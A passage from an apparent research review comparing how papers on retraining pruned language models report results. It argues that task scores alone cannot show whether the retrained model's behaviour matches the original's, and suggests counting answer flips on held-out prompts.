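Of these five papers, only Lee and colleagues' reports how well a retrained model agrees with the original's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues train their model to be close to the original but report only task scores and a judge's ratings. Shrestha and colleagues report task scores, and Li and colleagues report task scores, perplexity and sample texts. Tang and colleagues use KL divergence to choose ranks, but they report only task scores and perplexity.

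Task scores can still rule out a full return to the original's behaviour. ShortOPD's model solved 62.7% of GSM8K problems and the original solved 88.1%, so at least 25.4% of the answers flipped from right to wrong. Every other generation result above that remains far below the original's also rules out a full return.

Equal scores are harder to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues applied ShortOPD after ordinary fine-tuning, the pruned model scored 89.93% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the same as the original. Even so, anywhere from none to 20% of its answers may have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

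Retraining therefore restores fluency and also a good part of the model's ability on the kinds of task the retraining covers. None of these recipes fully restored the original's behaviour in writing, and we can't determine from the published scores whether any of them did for multiple choice. Anyone who trains by matching probabilities could check this with little extra work, since they already run both models on the same text. They would only need to run both on prompts held back from training and count the flips.
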